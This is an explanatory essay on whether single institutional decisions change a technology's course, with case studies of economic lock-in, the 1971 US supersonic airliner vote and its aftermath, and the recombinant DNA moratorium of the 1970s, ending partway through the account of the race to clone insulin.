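# How often single institutional decisions have changed the course of a technology

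## What it would take for one decision to change a technology's course

Histories of technology often credit or blame a single institutional decision for what became of a technology, such as a legislative vote, a court ruling, a moratorium among scientists or a company's choice of product. Economists, historians and sociologists have argued for about a century over how accurate such accounts can be, and people now make similar claims about the future of artificial intelligence.

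In March 1971 Congress refused further money for the prototypes of an American supersonic airliner that Boeing was developing with federal funds, and the programme ended. Some people conclude that the vote kept supersonic passenger travel from becoming ordinary. This is a credit claim, a statement that one identifiable decision caused a technology's later path. Nobody disputes that the vote took place or that supersonic travel stayed rare, but the claim also depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened had Congress approved the money. If airlines would have declined to buy the finished aircraft, the programme would have failed anyway and the vote only ended it sooner.

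### Four outcomes and four tests

A technology's trajectory is the path it takes over decades: whether anyone builds it, when, where, in what form, and how widely people use it. A decision can delay a technology, move the work to another country, change the technology's design or use, or lead to its lasting abandonment. Only the last two count here as redirection, because after a delay or a move the technology follows the same path later or elsewhere. If a country bans a product and a neighbour builds it instead, the ban may have done the country great harm, but it has not redirected the technology. Many decisions have none of these effects because they only formalise a change already under way.

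Telling a delay from an abandonment is harder in practice than it sounds. The two can look the same for the first ten years, so a judgment that seemed safe in 1985 may now look wrong.

Four tests help show whether a single decision changed a technology's course. The first is whether the decision was close. If three senators could have swung a vote, it is easy to imagine the opposite result, whereas a unanimous vote usually reflects pressures that would have led to a similar outcome some other way. The second is whether others would soon have decided the same. If a second court was ready to make the same ruling, the first court's ruling affected little beyond the timing. The third is whether places that decided differently had different outcomes. This comparison is the closest history comes to an experiment, although countries trade with and copy one another, so they are never fully independent.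 The fourth is whether the result survived later chances to reverse it. Survival alone proves little, because people also leave a decision in place when it gave them what they would have chosen anyway.

Each case below ends with a verdict in these terms. The cases are famous, so they are unlikely to be typical, a problem known as selection bias.

### Early choices that fix a path

Two traditions in the study of technology lead people to expect very different answers about whether one decision can change a technology's course. In one, early choices can fix a path for a very long time because investment, skills and standards build up around them and make them hard to undo. Economists call this lock-in. The standard model of it comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers technologies with increasing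 returns, meaning that each one improves as more people adopt it.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version of the model in *Path Dependence*. Two designs, A and B, compete. Half of all adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. An adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the design she prefers and 8 from the other, plus one point for every ten people who already use the design she picks. The table is for an adopter who naturally prefers B.

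| Already using A | Already using B | Her payoff from A | Her payoff from B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 50 | 40 | 13 | 14 | B |
| 80 | 60 | 16 | 16 | tie |
| 90 | 60 | 17 | 16 | A |

While neither design leads by more than 20 users, everyone follows her own taste, and each new user is equally likely to move the lead toward A or B. Once A is more than 20 ahead, even people who like B choose A, so A's lead can only grow and A has locked in. If adopters follow their own taste when a lead of exactly 20 makes the designs equally attractive to them, A and B start with an even chance of locking in, and on average 441 adopters arrive before one of them does.

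If a government department orders ten units of A at the very start, A's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 74 percent. The same order changes nothing if B already leads by 100, because everyone goes on choosing B. So one decision can matter a great deal in Arthur's model, but only while either technology can still win, and even then it doesn't guarantee the result.

The effect also requires increasing returns. An earlier working paper by Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, covers the opposite case, in which adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for instance, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. The design that falls behind then becomes the better buy, market shares move back towards an even split, and an early order has no lasting effect. Arthur concluded that historians should explain the outcome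 by costs and preferences when returns diminish, but that small events can decide it when returns increase.

A bad result can occur even without chance. In another of Arthur's examples, every adopter has the same tastes. Design A pays the first adopter 10 and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains three points with every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next, and every later adopter chooses A too. After 90 adoptions A pays 19, whereas B would have paid 31. If the payoffs rise evenly, the first hundred adopters collect a total of 1,495 points, but would have collected 1,885 with B.

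The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real markets include people who look ahead. In Puffert's summary of their argument, the owner of B, the better design, can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss later, so the inferior design should not win unless correcting the mistake would cost more than it saved. Puffert answers that foresight fails with new technologies. Buyers and sellers may believe that A will stay ahead and learn otherwise only after the market has settled. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, a well-placed official or executive adds little, because someone seeking a profit would have made the correction anyway.

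Both camps argue over the typewriter keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine, partly to stop its typebars from jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington all but completed the layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s Americans owned perhaps 5,000 of these machines. Rival firms then brought out typewriters that avoided the jamming problem, some with a more sensible layout that put ten of the most common letters in the home row. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which led more typists to learn that keyboard. Rival makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the makers adopted Remington's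 layout. By David's account, the industry was locked in to QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David attributed this to three conditions acting together: the machine and the typist's skill had to match, the whole system grew cheaper to use as more people joined it, and nobody could easily recover the investment in training. He also thought the result was a mistake. He said the rival Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, was so much faster that the US Navy found it could recoup the cost of retraining typists within ten days. But he cautioned that the story "does not establish how much of the world works this way."

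Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They traced the dramatic figures for Dvorak to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert, who sides with David on the history, reports a higher estimate of about 10 percent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that switching would still not be worthwhile. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in 2009 found no case of market participants staying with an inferior product. But a laboratory market has no typists with years of practice, and in David's account typists' skills kept QWERTY in place.

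Most of the dispute over QWERTY is about whether the market chose badly. Redirection requires only that another layout could have won and would then have stayed, and on this point David's account has held up better than his efficiency figures. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that sellers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but as Puffert points out, they gave no evidence that sellers did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY is therefore a plausible change of form but a poor example of a decisive decision, because any credit belongs to scattered typing teachers and office managers, none of whom was choosing a standard for the world.

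Lock-in does not have to be permanent, either. British railways hauled coal in very small wagons well into the twentieth century, and the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons in 1915. The historian Peter Scott estimates that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the rules required railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, and replacement of the old wagons soon followed. Puffert cites this as an example of inefficiency that lasted for decades, but it is also an example of a later decision undoing an earlier one once somebody had the authority to change the rules.

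### Inventions that arrive whoever decides

David introduces Sholes as "the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter." The joke fits the other tradition, whose members hold that a technology arrives when conditions are ready for it, regardless of any one person's decisions. Without Sholes, the top row of keys might well have been different, but someone else would very likely have produced a typewriter.

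In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a classic list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out the calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas took this to mean that an invention depends mainly on existing knowledge and tools. Once these are available, someone will combine them, and the loss of any one inventor causes little delay.

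An obvious objection is that many inventions have only one recorded inventor. Robert Merton, another sociologist, answered it in 1961. He noted that scientists who learn that a rival has beaten them commonly drop the work or never publish it, so many discoveries credited to one person were also being pursued by others. This is surely true of some discoveries, but as a general rule it is hard to refute, since almost any discovery might have had a rival who gave up without leaving a record.

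The list has a more serious limit as evidence about institutional decisions. It concerns who first thought of a thing, which legislatures and regulators seldom control. They control money, permission and timing. Two people may invent the same machine in the same year, but one's government may subsidise it while the other's forbids its sale. Simultaneous invention is good evidence against crediting a technology's existence to one inventor, but much weaker evidence about how widely, or in what form, people later use it.

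Critics call the strong version of this tradition technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and carries society along with it. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that a later generation of scholars rejected this view. They studied particular inventions closely, found people with competing visions making choices throughout, and concluded that nothing was predetermined. Dafoe thinks they were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the large patterns, such as the steady rise over centuries in the speed of transport and the strength of materials.

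His own middle position dates from an article of 1915's centenary decade, published in 2015, and it puts the constraint in rivalry between groups.

 

A new technology lets people do something but does not force them to. If one group adopts it and gains an advantage, though, the others come under pressure to follow or lose ground. In the interview, he replied to the old saying that technology merely opens the door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

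The argument holds only if the technology gives its users a real military or economic edge and the groups compete seriously enough that one that abstains loses resources to the rest. It applies mainly to large-scale, long-run outcomes, such as whether industrial societies end up with electric power, and much less to which firm supplies it or in which decade. A decision can matter more where a technology gives no such edge or where rivals can agree to hold back together.

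Dafoe also said that claims of path dependence, the economists' term for outcomes that depend on earlier events, are probably often overstated. But in the same conversation he said that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. Both remarks can be true if individuals can change the outcome at only a few moments. Those moments are hard to identify in advance, and his conditions only partly help.

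### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Judging whether a decision changed a technology's course requires imagining that it had gone the other way, and it is easy to imagine whatever outcome suits the argument. Two rules limit this. The first is to change as little as possible besides the decision, leaving the prices, knowledge and people of the time as they were. A counterfactual that also needs a different president and cheaper fuel no longer isolates the decision's effect. The second is to consider what others would have done next, since losers may appeal, rivals may step in and customers may refuse to buy.

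Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a good test case. The British engineer George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, to the gauge of the mining tramway where he had learned his trade, 4 feet 8½ inches. A rival team competing for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The smallest change to history that would have produced a different gauge is therefore to give the rivals the job. Puffert's research suggests that many other railways would then have copied their gauge. The Liverpool line served as the model for early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America, and later lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined.

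All four tests suggest that the contract made a difference. A real competitor had proposed a different plan, so the choice was open, though the record does not show how close that plan came to winning. Other engineers would not soon have settled on Stephenson's gauge, since most have favoured a broader one. Places that began with another gauge often kept it. Spain still has its own, and the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has been an obstacle to change. Stephenson's gauge has also lasted nearly two centuries despite chances to replace it, and Britain's Great Western Railway, which used a broader gauge, abandoned it in 1892. The contract changed the form of the technology, and only fairly modestly, because Britain would have had railways at about the same time with either gauge.

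## The 1971 vote against the American supersonic airliner

People credit the 1971 vote with settling whether ordinary travellers would have supersonic airliners at all, whereas the contract that fixed Stephenson's gauge settled only the width of a track.

The American programme began as a response to the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build together. In June 1963 Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes. President Kennedy announced an American rival the next day, according to Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*. Because no manufacturer would have built such an aircraft with its own money, the government offered to pay three-quarters of the development cost, and it later raised its share of the prototype work to nine-tenths. The government put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates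 flying, in charge.

Officials already had reasons for doubt. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates in Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". In *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history from the 1970s, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argue that the officials involved seem to have known that the aircraft was premature but saw no escape from international competition. Dafoe described the same kind of pressure, but with military advantage at stake instead of exports and national prestige. Kennedy himself told Congress that the project could fail because the engineering might not work, the aircraft might not be profitable, or its sonic booms might disturb the public too much.

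A sonic boom is the shock wave that an aircraft drags along the ground while it flies faster than sound. Engineers measure its strength as the jump in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal limited the boom to 1.5 during cruise and 2 during acceleration. The aircraft was to weigh 350,000 pounds and cost airlines about as much to run as an ordinary jet.

Boeing won the competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, whose wings were to spread for take-off and fold back for fast flight. Lockheed had offered a simpler fixed wing. In 1968 Boeing abandoned the swing-wing because the machinery that held and moved the wings weighed too much. The FAA could then accept a smaller aircraft that would lose money or a larger one with a louder boom, or it could cancel. It chose the larger aircraft. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an official told the *New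 York Times*. The design grew to 750,000 pounds, as heavy as a Boeing 747, with an expected boom of 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. A panel of outside experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the programme. Nixon still went ahead in September, saying he wanted the United States to continue leading the world in air transport. Primack and von Hippel judged that all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping had been met by then.

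### The votes of 1970 and 1971

Congress had paid for the aircraft every year for a decade. In May 1970 the House narrowly approved the money again, but in December the Senate voted to cut all of it. The two chambers compromised by funding the work until March 1971 and promising a separate vote on whether to continue.

| Date | Chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 52 to 41 to cut the money |
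| 18 March 1971 | House | 215 to 204 against further money |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51 to 46 against restoring it |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 201 to 197 to revive the programme |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58 to 37 against reviving it |

The aircraft lost by eleven votes in the House and five in the Senate, though popular accounts sometimes say it lost by one. The margins were still thin. If six representatives or three senators had changed sides in March, the result in their chamber would have flipped. Because both chambers voted no, the aircraft would have needed both groups to switch to win outright. A change in the Senate alone would have led to another round of bargaining like the one in December.

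The May votes are less well known than the Senate's close vote less than two months earlier, but more informative. The House reversed its position by four votes and chose to spend the money set aside for closing the programme on continuing it. But Boeing's chairman, William Allen, then said that a restart would cost at least half a billion dollars, and the Senate rejected the plan by 21 votes, a wider margin against the aircraft than before.

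The sum at stake in March was also small. It would have funded work on two prototypes until the end of the government's financial year in June. Supporters would then have had to win another vote for the next year's money, and later another for the far larger cost of production.

### What turned Congress against it

By 1971 the government had spent nearly a billion dollars and no American supersonic airliner had flown, which made the program easy to criticize on cost. Environmental opponents objected to the sonic boom, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. To find out which objections mattered, Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, paying particular attention to those who had switched from support to opposition, and compared the answers with reports from the time. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case would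 have been strong enough alone.

Politicians' recollections three years later are weak evidence of their motives, and the two causes were hard to separate. In many of its market forecasts, the FAA had assumed that the aircraft would fly at full speed over land. If people on the ground would not put up with the sonic boom, the aircraft could fly at full speed only over oceans and fewer would sell, so the boom was also an economic problem.

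The FAA had good evidence on the sonic boom from 1964, when it exposed the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, below the limit in Kennedy's proposal. At the end, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, for which the government paid $218,000. A quarter of the population unwilling to tolerate the booms was a serious obstacle for a service that would cross many cities every day, though supporters could read the 73 percent as acceptance. The final design of the 2707 would also have been considerably louder.

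Few people outside government knew of the problem until 1967, when William Shurcliff, a physicist at the Harvard-MIT electron accelerator, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom with the biologist John Edsall. Shurcliff ran it mostly in the evenings. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, many of which reprinted his maps of the "bang zone", and his handbook sold more than 100,000 copies. Primack and von Hippel give him the most credit for making supersonic airline flights over the United States impossible. They were sympathetic to him, as scientists who wanted more scientists to speak up in public. Their claim also covers only overland flight, not the fate of the aircraft.

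The administration kept the report of Garwin's panel confidential until after the votes, but Garwin testified publicly before Congress and compared the aircraft's noise at take-off to that of fifty jumbo jets leaving at once. The aircraft was noisy partly because the FAA, to save weight, had picked General Electric's afterburning engine over a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney.

The swing-wing seldom appears among the reasons for the defeat, but it may have mattered as much as any of them. Its failure delayed the programme by several years, during which organised opposition developed. Had the FAA chosen Lockheed's fixed wing in 1966, prototypes might well have been flying before most members of Congress had heard of the environmental objections, and legislators find it harder to cancel an aircraft that already flies. The FAA's choice could reasonably be called the American programme's decisive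 moment, five years before the vote. But it concerned only two prototypes, and choosing Lockheed would not have made the aircraft cheaper to run.

### The ozone argument

Supersonic airliners cruise in the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone shielding the ground from ultraviolet light. Air there mixes slowly, so exhaust can stay for years. The earliest warnings concerned water vapour in the exhaust. In early March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House committee that vapour from a large fleet would thin the ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Supporters of the aircraft mocked him for his interest in unidentified flying objects.

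A better argument came from Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, who pointed to the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Nitric oxide (NO) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). The nitrogen dioxide meets a loose oxygen atom, gives up its extra one, and turns back into nitric oxide:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Together, these reactions convert an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and regenerate the nitric oxide. One nitric oxide molecule can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Johnston calculated that a fleet of 500 aircraft might cut the ozone layer by as much as half.

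He worked this out in the weeks around the March votes and published it in *Science* in August. A draft leaked to the press in May, days before the Senate refused to revive the programme. The stronger version of the ozone argument is therefore very unlikely to have decided the March votes, although McDonald's version and general unease about the atmosphere may have moved a few members. The margins were five and eleven votes, so a few members could have been enough, but nothing in the record shows whether these concerns changed the outcome.

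Estimates of ozone loss kept changing after the vote. Congress paid for a large federal study, which in 1974 supported the concern about big fleets. In the late 1970s chemists remeasured some of the key reactions, and several models then predicted little loss or even a slight gain in ozone. Later models again predicted a loss, but it was smaller than Johnston's upper figure and depended strongly on how high the aircraft fly. Concorde's fleet was far too small to affect ozone significantly. The dispute had a longer effect on chemistry than on aviation, because it drew researchers to the catalytic destruction of ozone shortly before others identified the same kind of threat from chlorofluorocarbons.

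### The countries that went ahead

Three other governments built supersonic airliners, which makes this case unusually good for testing what would have happened had the vote gone the other way. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 both carried paying passengers, the Tu-144 for seven months, although National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) describes Concorde as the only passenger jet to have flown faster than sound.

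| | Concorde | Tu-144 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 |
| Number built, with prototypes | 20 | 16 |
| Airlines that flew it | British Airways and Air France, 14 aircraft between them | Aeroflot |
| Passenger service | 1976 to 2003 | November 1977 to June 1978 |
| Fuel per seat | Roughly three times that of an early Boeing 747 | Higher than Concorde's |

Britain and France estimated in 1962 that developing Concorde would cost £150 million to £170 million. By the time it entered service they had spent well over £1 billion, and they recovered almost none of it. Airlines had taken more than 70 options, but only the two countries' own carriers bought the aircraft, with help from their governments, and the makers sold the last few for a token price. British Airways was later able to run its Concordes at an operating profit because taxpayers had already paid to design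 and build them. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000, traffic never fully recovered, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

The Tu-144 did worse. One broke up in front of the crowd at the 1973 Paris Air Show. The version that entered service needed its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to hold twice the speed of sound, and it could barely fly the 2,000 miles from Moscow to Alma-Ata. Aeroflot carried about 3,200 people on 55 passenger flights and stopped days after an improved model crashed on a test flight. The Soviet state paid for everything, and there is no reliable total for the cost.

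These governments had strong reasons to make the aircraft succeed, but they could not create a market for it. They were willing to lose money for years and could tell the airlines they controlled to buy the aircraft, and the Soviet government did not have to worry much about residents complaining of the boom.

### Whether an American aircraft would have done better

The 2707 would have had about 234 seats to Concorde's 100, and larger aircraft tend to use less fuel per seat. Maximum take-off weight per seat gives a rough comparison, since fuel makes up about half the take-off weight of a long-range jet. Concorde weighed about 4,100 pounds per seat, the 2707 would have weighed about 3,200, and the first 747s weighed about 2,000. By this measure, the 2707 would have closed a little under half the gap between Concorde and the 747. Airlines had reserved 122 places in the queue for the 2707, more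 than for Concorde.

But an airline could reserve an aircraft cheaply to avoid being left behind. On 31 January 1973 Pan American and TWA, the two American airlines with the most to gain on the Atlantic, gave up their options on Concorde, and most of the other airlines followed. Their reasons were its running costs, range and small number of seats. The oil shock came nine months later and raised the price of crude from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by early 1974, which hurt the aircraft that burned the most fuel. On Boeing's schedule the prototypes would have been in flight tests at the time, with the first airline service still about four years away, so the company would have needed billions for production just as its main customers were losing interest.

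Aircraft do have increasing returns of the kind in Arthur's model, because a long production run spreads the cost of design and workers learn to build more cheaply. Supporters of the 2707 can argue that a large American programme would have started that process, which Concorde's run of 14 could not, and that a second generation would have fixed the faults of the first. But the 747 had the same advantages and a long head start, and more sales would have done little to reduce the fuel that supersonic flight requires. The 2707's planned range of 4,000 miles was also too short to fly from San Francisco to Tokyo without a stop.

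NASA and Boeing later provided a check on this. From 1990 to 1999 they worked on a supersonic airliner for about 300 passengers, with better engines and materials than anyone had in 1971. The work ended without a vote against it in Congress, after Boeing concluded that it could not meet noise limits and still make the aircraft profitable.

If Congress had voted to keep funding the airliner, the program would most likely have produced two prototypes, used a few hundred million dollars more in public money, and been cancelled sometime between 1973 and 1976. A small fleet flying the Atlantic at public expense was possible but less likely, because the United States had no state airline that it could press into buying the planes.

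### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, and this rule is the main alternative to the vote as the decisive act. (Primack and von Hippel date it to 1972, but FAA (2021), in a notice on special permits for such flights, gives 1973.) The prohibition, which has lasted more than fifty years, applied to every future civil aircraft, whoever paid for it, and kept supersonic airliners from using their speed in the world's largest air travel market.

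The FAA, however, had little choice but to set some kind of limit. Nixon's transport secretary had promised in 1969 that the American aircraft would not fly supersonically over the country, and after the sonic boom tests over Oklahoma City it is hard to imagine any administration allowing daily booms over its voters. Several European governments restricted such flights around the same time.

The kind of limit was more open to choice. The FAA banned supersonic speeds without setting a noise standard, so quiet supersonic aircraft were as illegal as loud ones, and nobody could earn money by designing a quiet one. For the first thirty years this probably made no difference, because engineers could not yet build an aircraft that would have passed a sensible noise limit. In 2003, NASA and its partners first showed in flight that reshaping an aircraft's nose softens its sonic boom. If the ban held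 the technology back, it did so mostly after that.

On 6 June 2025, President Trump signed an order that gave the FAA 180 days to repeal that rule. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026), operators would need the FAA's approval, and the boom at the surface could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. The average boom over Oklahoma City was about twelve times as strong, and the 2707's in cruise would have been eighteen times as strong. Neither Concorde nor the 2707 could have flown at full speed over land under the proposed rule, so even a better rule in 1973 would not have saved them.

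An aircraft can stay under the limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which bends the shock wave upward before it reaches the ground. Aerospace America notes that the proposed limit applies to pressure, not decibels or annoyance. How loud a boom seems also depends on how suddenly the pressure rises, so the standard may not give full credit to designs that soften the boom without removing it.

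Public comments closed in August, but by early December 2026 the FAA had not issued a final rule, so the 1973 ban remained in force. The agency has promised a separate rule on take-off and landing noise and aims to finish both by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*. Congress may lift the ban itself. By June, the House had passed a bill to do so (Tech Times, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*, 2026), and in August Congress was still considering it (the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026).

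NASA's X-59 is a research aircraft meant to test whether people will accept a softer sonic boom. It first flew in October 2025 and broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026. By late October it had made more than 40 flights and reached 1.53 times the speed of sound (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). NASA took ownership from the builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November (D'Urso, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*, 2026). The team has yet to measure the boom systematically. Once it has, it will fly the aircraft over towns and ask residents what they heard, in a gentler version of the 1964 test.

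The company closest to selling an aircraft is Boom Supersonic, which flew a small demonstrator past the speed of sound in 2025 and plans an airliner called Overture. Its target for Overture was 2029, but in October Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, a prospective customer, said "it's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). In November Boom ran the core of its prototype engine for the first time (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). The company also intends to sell that core for generating electricity, which would give it income that does not depend on airlines.

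### Verdict

The March 1971 votes were close, and a handful of legislators could have reversed them, but little else would have changed. Congress would have faced the same question again within months, and Pan American and TWA turned down Concorde in January 1973. Britain and France went ahead and ended up with 14 Concordes in regular service on a few routes. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months, and eventually supersonic passenger travel ended altogether. These outcomes were not fully independent of American choices, since the ban on supersonic flight over land shrank Concorde's market and the New York airport authority kept it out of Kennedy airport until late 1977. But the two airlines rejected Concorde even for Atlantic routes, where the ban did not apply. The result of the vote has lasted, through the Senate's refusal in May 1971 and the abandoned programme of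 the 1990s, because the costs that led to it have remained.

The vote ended an American programme and probably saved a good deal of public money, but it did not change the course of the technology. The economics of fuel and seats would very likely have produced the same outcome within about five years. There is a somewhat stronger case that the overland ban caused part of the delay since about 2003. The size of its effect will be clearer if Overture or a similar aircraft goes on sale, because airlines will then have to decide again whether the speed is worth the fuel.

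## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed, 1974 to 1982

Airlines had little use for a supersonic airliner, so the project was already in trouble when Congress voted against it. By contrast, biologists in many countries wanted to work with recombinant DNA by 1974, and the people who asked for a halt were among the leaders of the field. The case therefore tests whether a decision can hold back a technology that people badly want.

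Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, add a gene from another organism such as a frog or a human, and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene every time it divides, so a flask of bacteria can supply large amounts of the gene and sometimes of the protein it encodes.

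### Five decisions under one name

The controversy involved five decisions, made by different people with different powers. Accounts usually focus on the one made in February 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

| Date | Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | A committee of American biologists | To ask scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments |
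| February 1975 | About 150 people at Asilomar | To resume most of the work under safety precautions |
| June 1976 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) | To set rules for the laboratories it funded |
| Summer 1976 to February 1977 | The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts | To halt the work locally, then allow it under an ordinance |
| 1977 | The US Congress | Nothing: members introduced 16 bills and passed none |

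Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to object. Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, their decision inadvertently left an opening for Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who worked with bacterial genes instead. In 1973 they showed that bacteria would copy spliced DNA.

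Other laboratories soon asked for the materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, a report from the height of the controversy, some of the requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. Berg was by then leading a committee on the hazards for the National Academy of Sciences, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily halt two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second inserted genes from animal viruses. They advised caution with other animal DNA and asked for no limits on the rest of the field. They also proposed an international conference and an NIH committee to write guidelines.

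The halt lasted seven months. The participants at Asilomar agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories took precautions suited to the risk, but they kept a few off limits. They approved the organisers' statement overwhelmingly, though Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against it.

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the next day, and the NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months later. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the two kinds of barrier they set. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. P2 added safety cabinets for some tasks, and in P3 air flowed inward through the whole laboratory.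 Biological containment, which concerned the bacteria, ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For the higher levels, scientists had to weaken that strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and show the NIH that it would be unlikely to survive an escape. The guidelines assigned a combination of levels to each type of experiment, and they bound only institutions that took federal money.

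The dispute in Cambridge was over a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor and a long-standing opponent of the university, called public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the council halted the research while a board of residents studied it. Talbot describes a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research, while Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. It heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended that the research go ahead. In February 1977 the council adopted the NIH guidelines as city law, banned P4 work and added a few requirements of its own.

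Congress came closest to replacing these rules with a statute. More than 100 witnesses testified before its committees, but members disagreed about many provisions, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

People have since claimed that the moratorium and the rules slowed the science, that they saved it from legislation, and that they made it safe. Each claim depends on a different assumption about what would have happened without them.

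### The race to clone insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin taken from pigs and cattle, and a bacterium that made human insulin would be very profitable. Several American groups competed to make one first, and the rules affected each of them differently.

The first goal at UCSF was to clone the rat insulin gene. The best plasmid for this was pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed to be easy to use and unlikely to spread between bacteria. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved it, but the guidelines also required the NIH's director to certify it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan describes how researchers mistook approval for permission. Boyer telephoned the news from Miami to his laboratory, and someone there telephoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the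 country for six months. Ullrich began work, and his colleague Peter Seeburg made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

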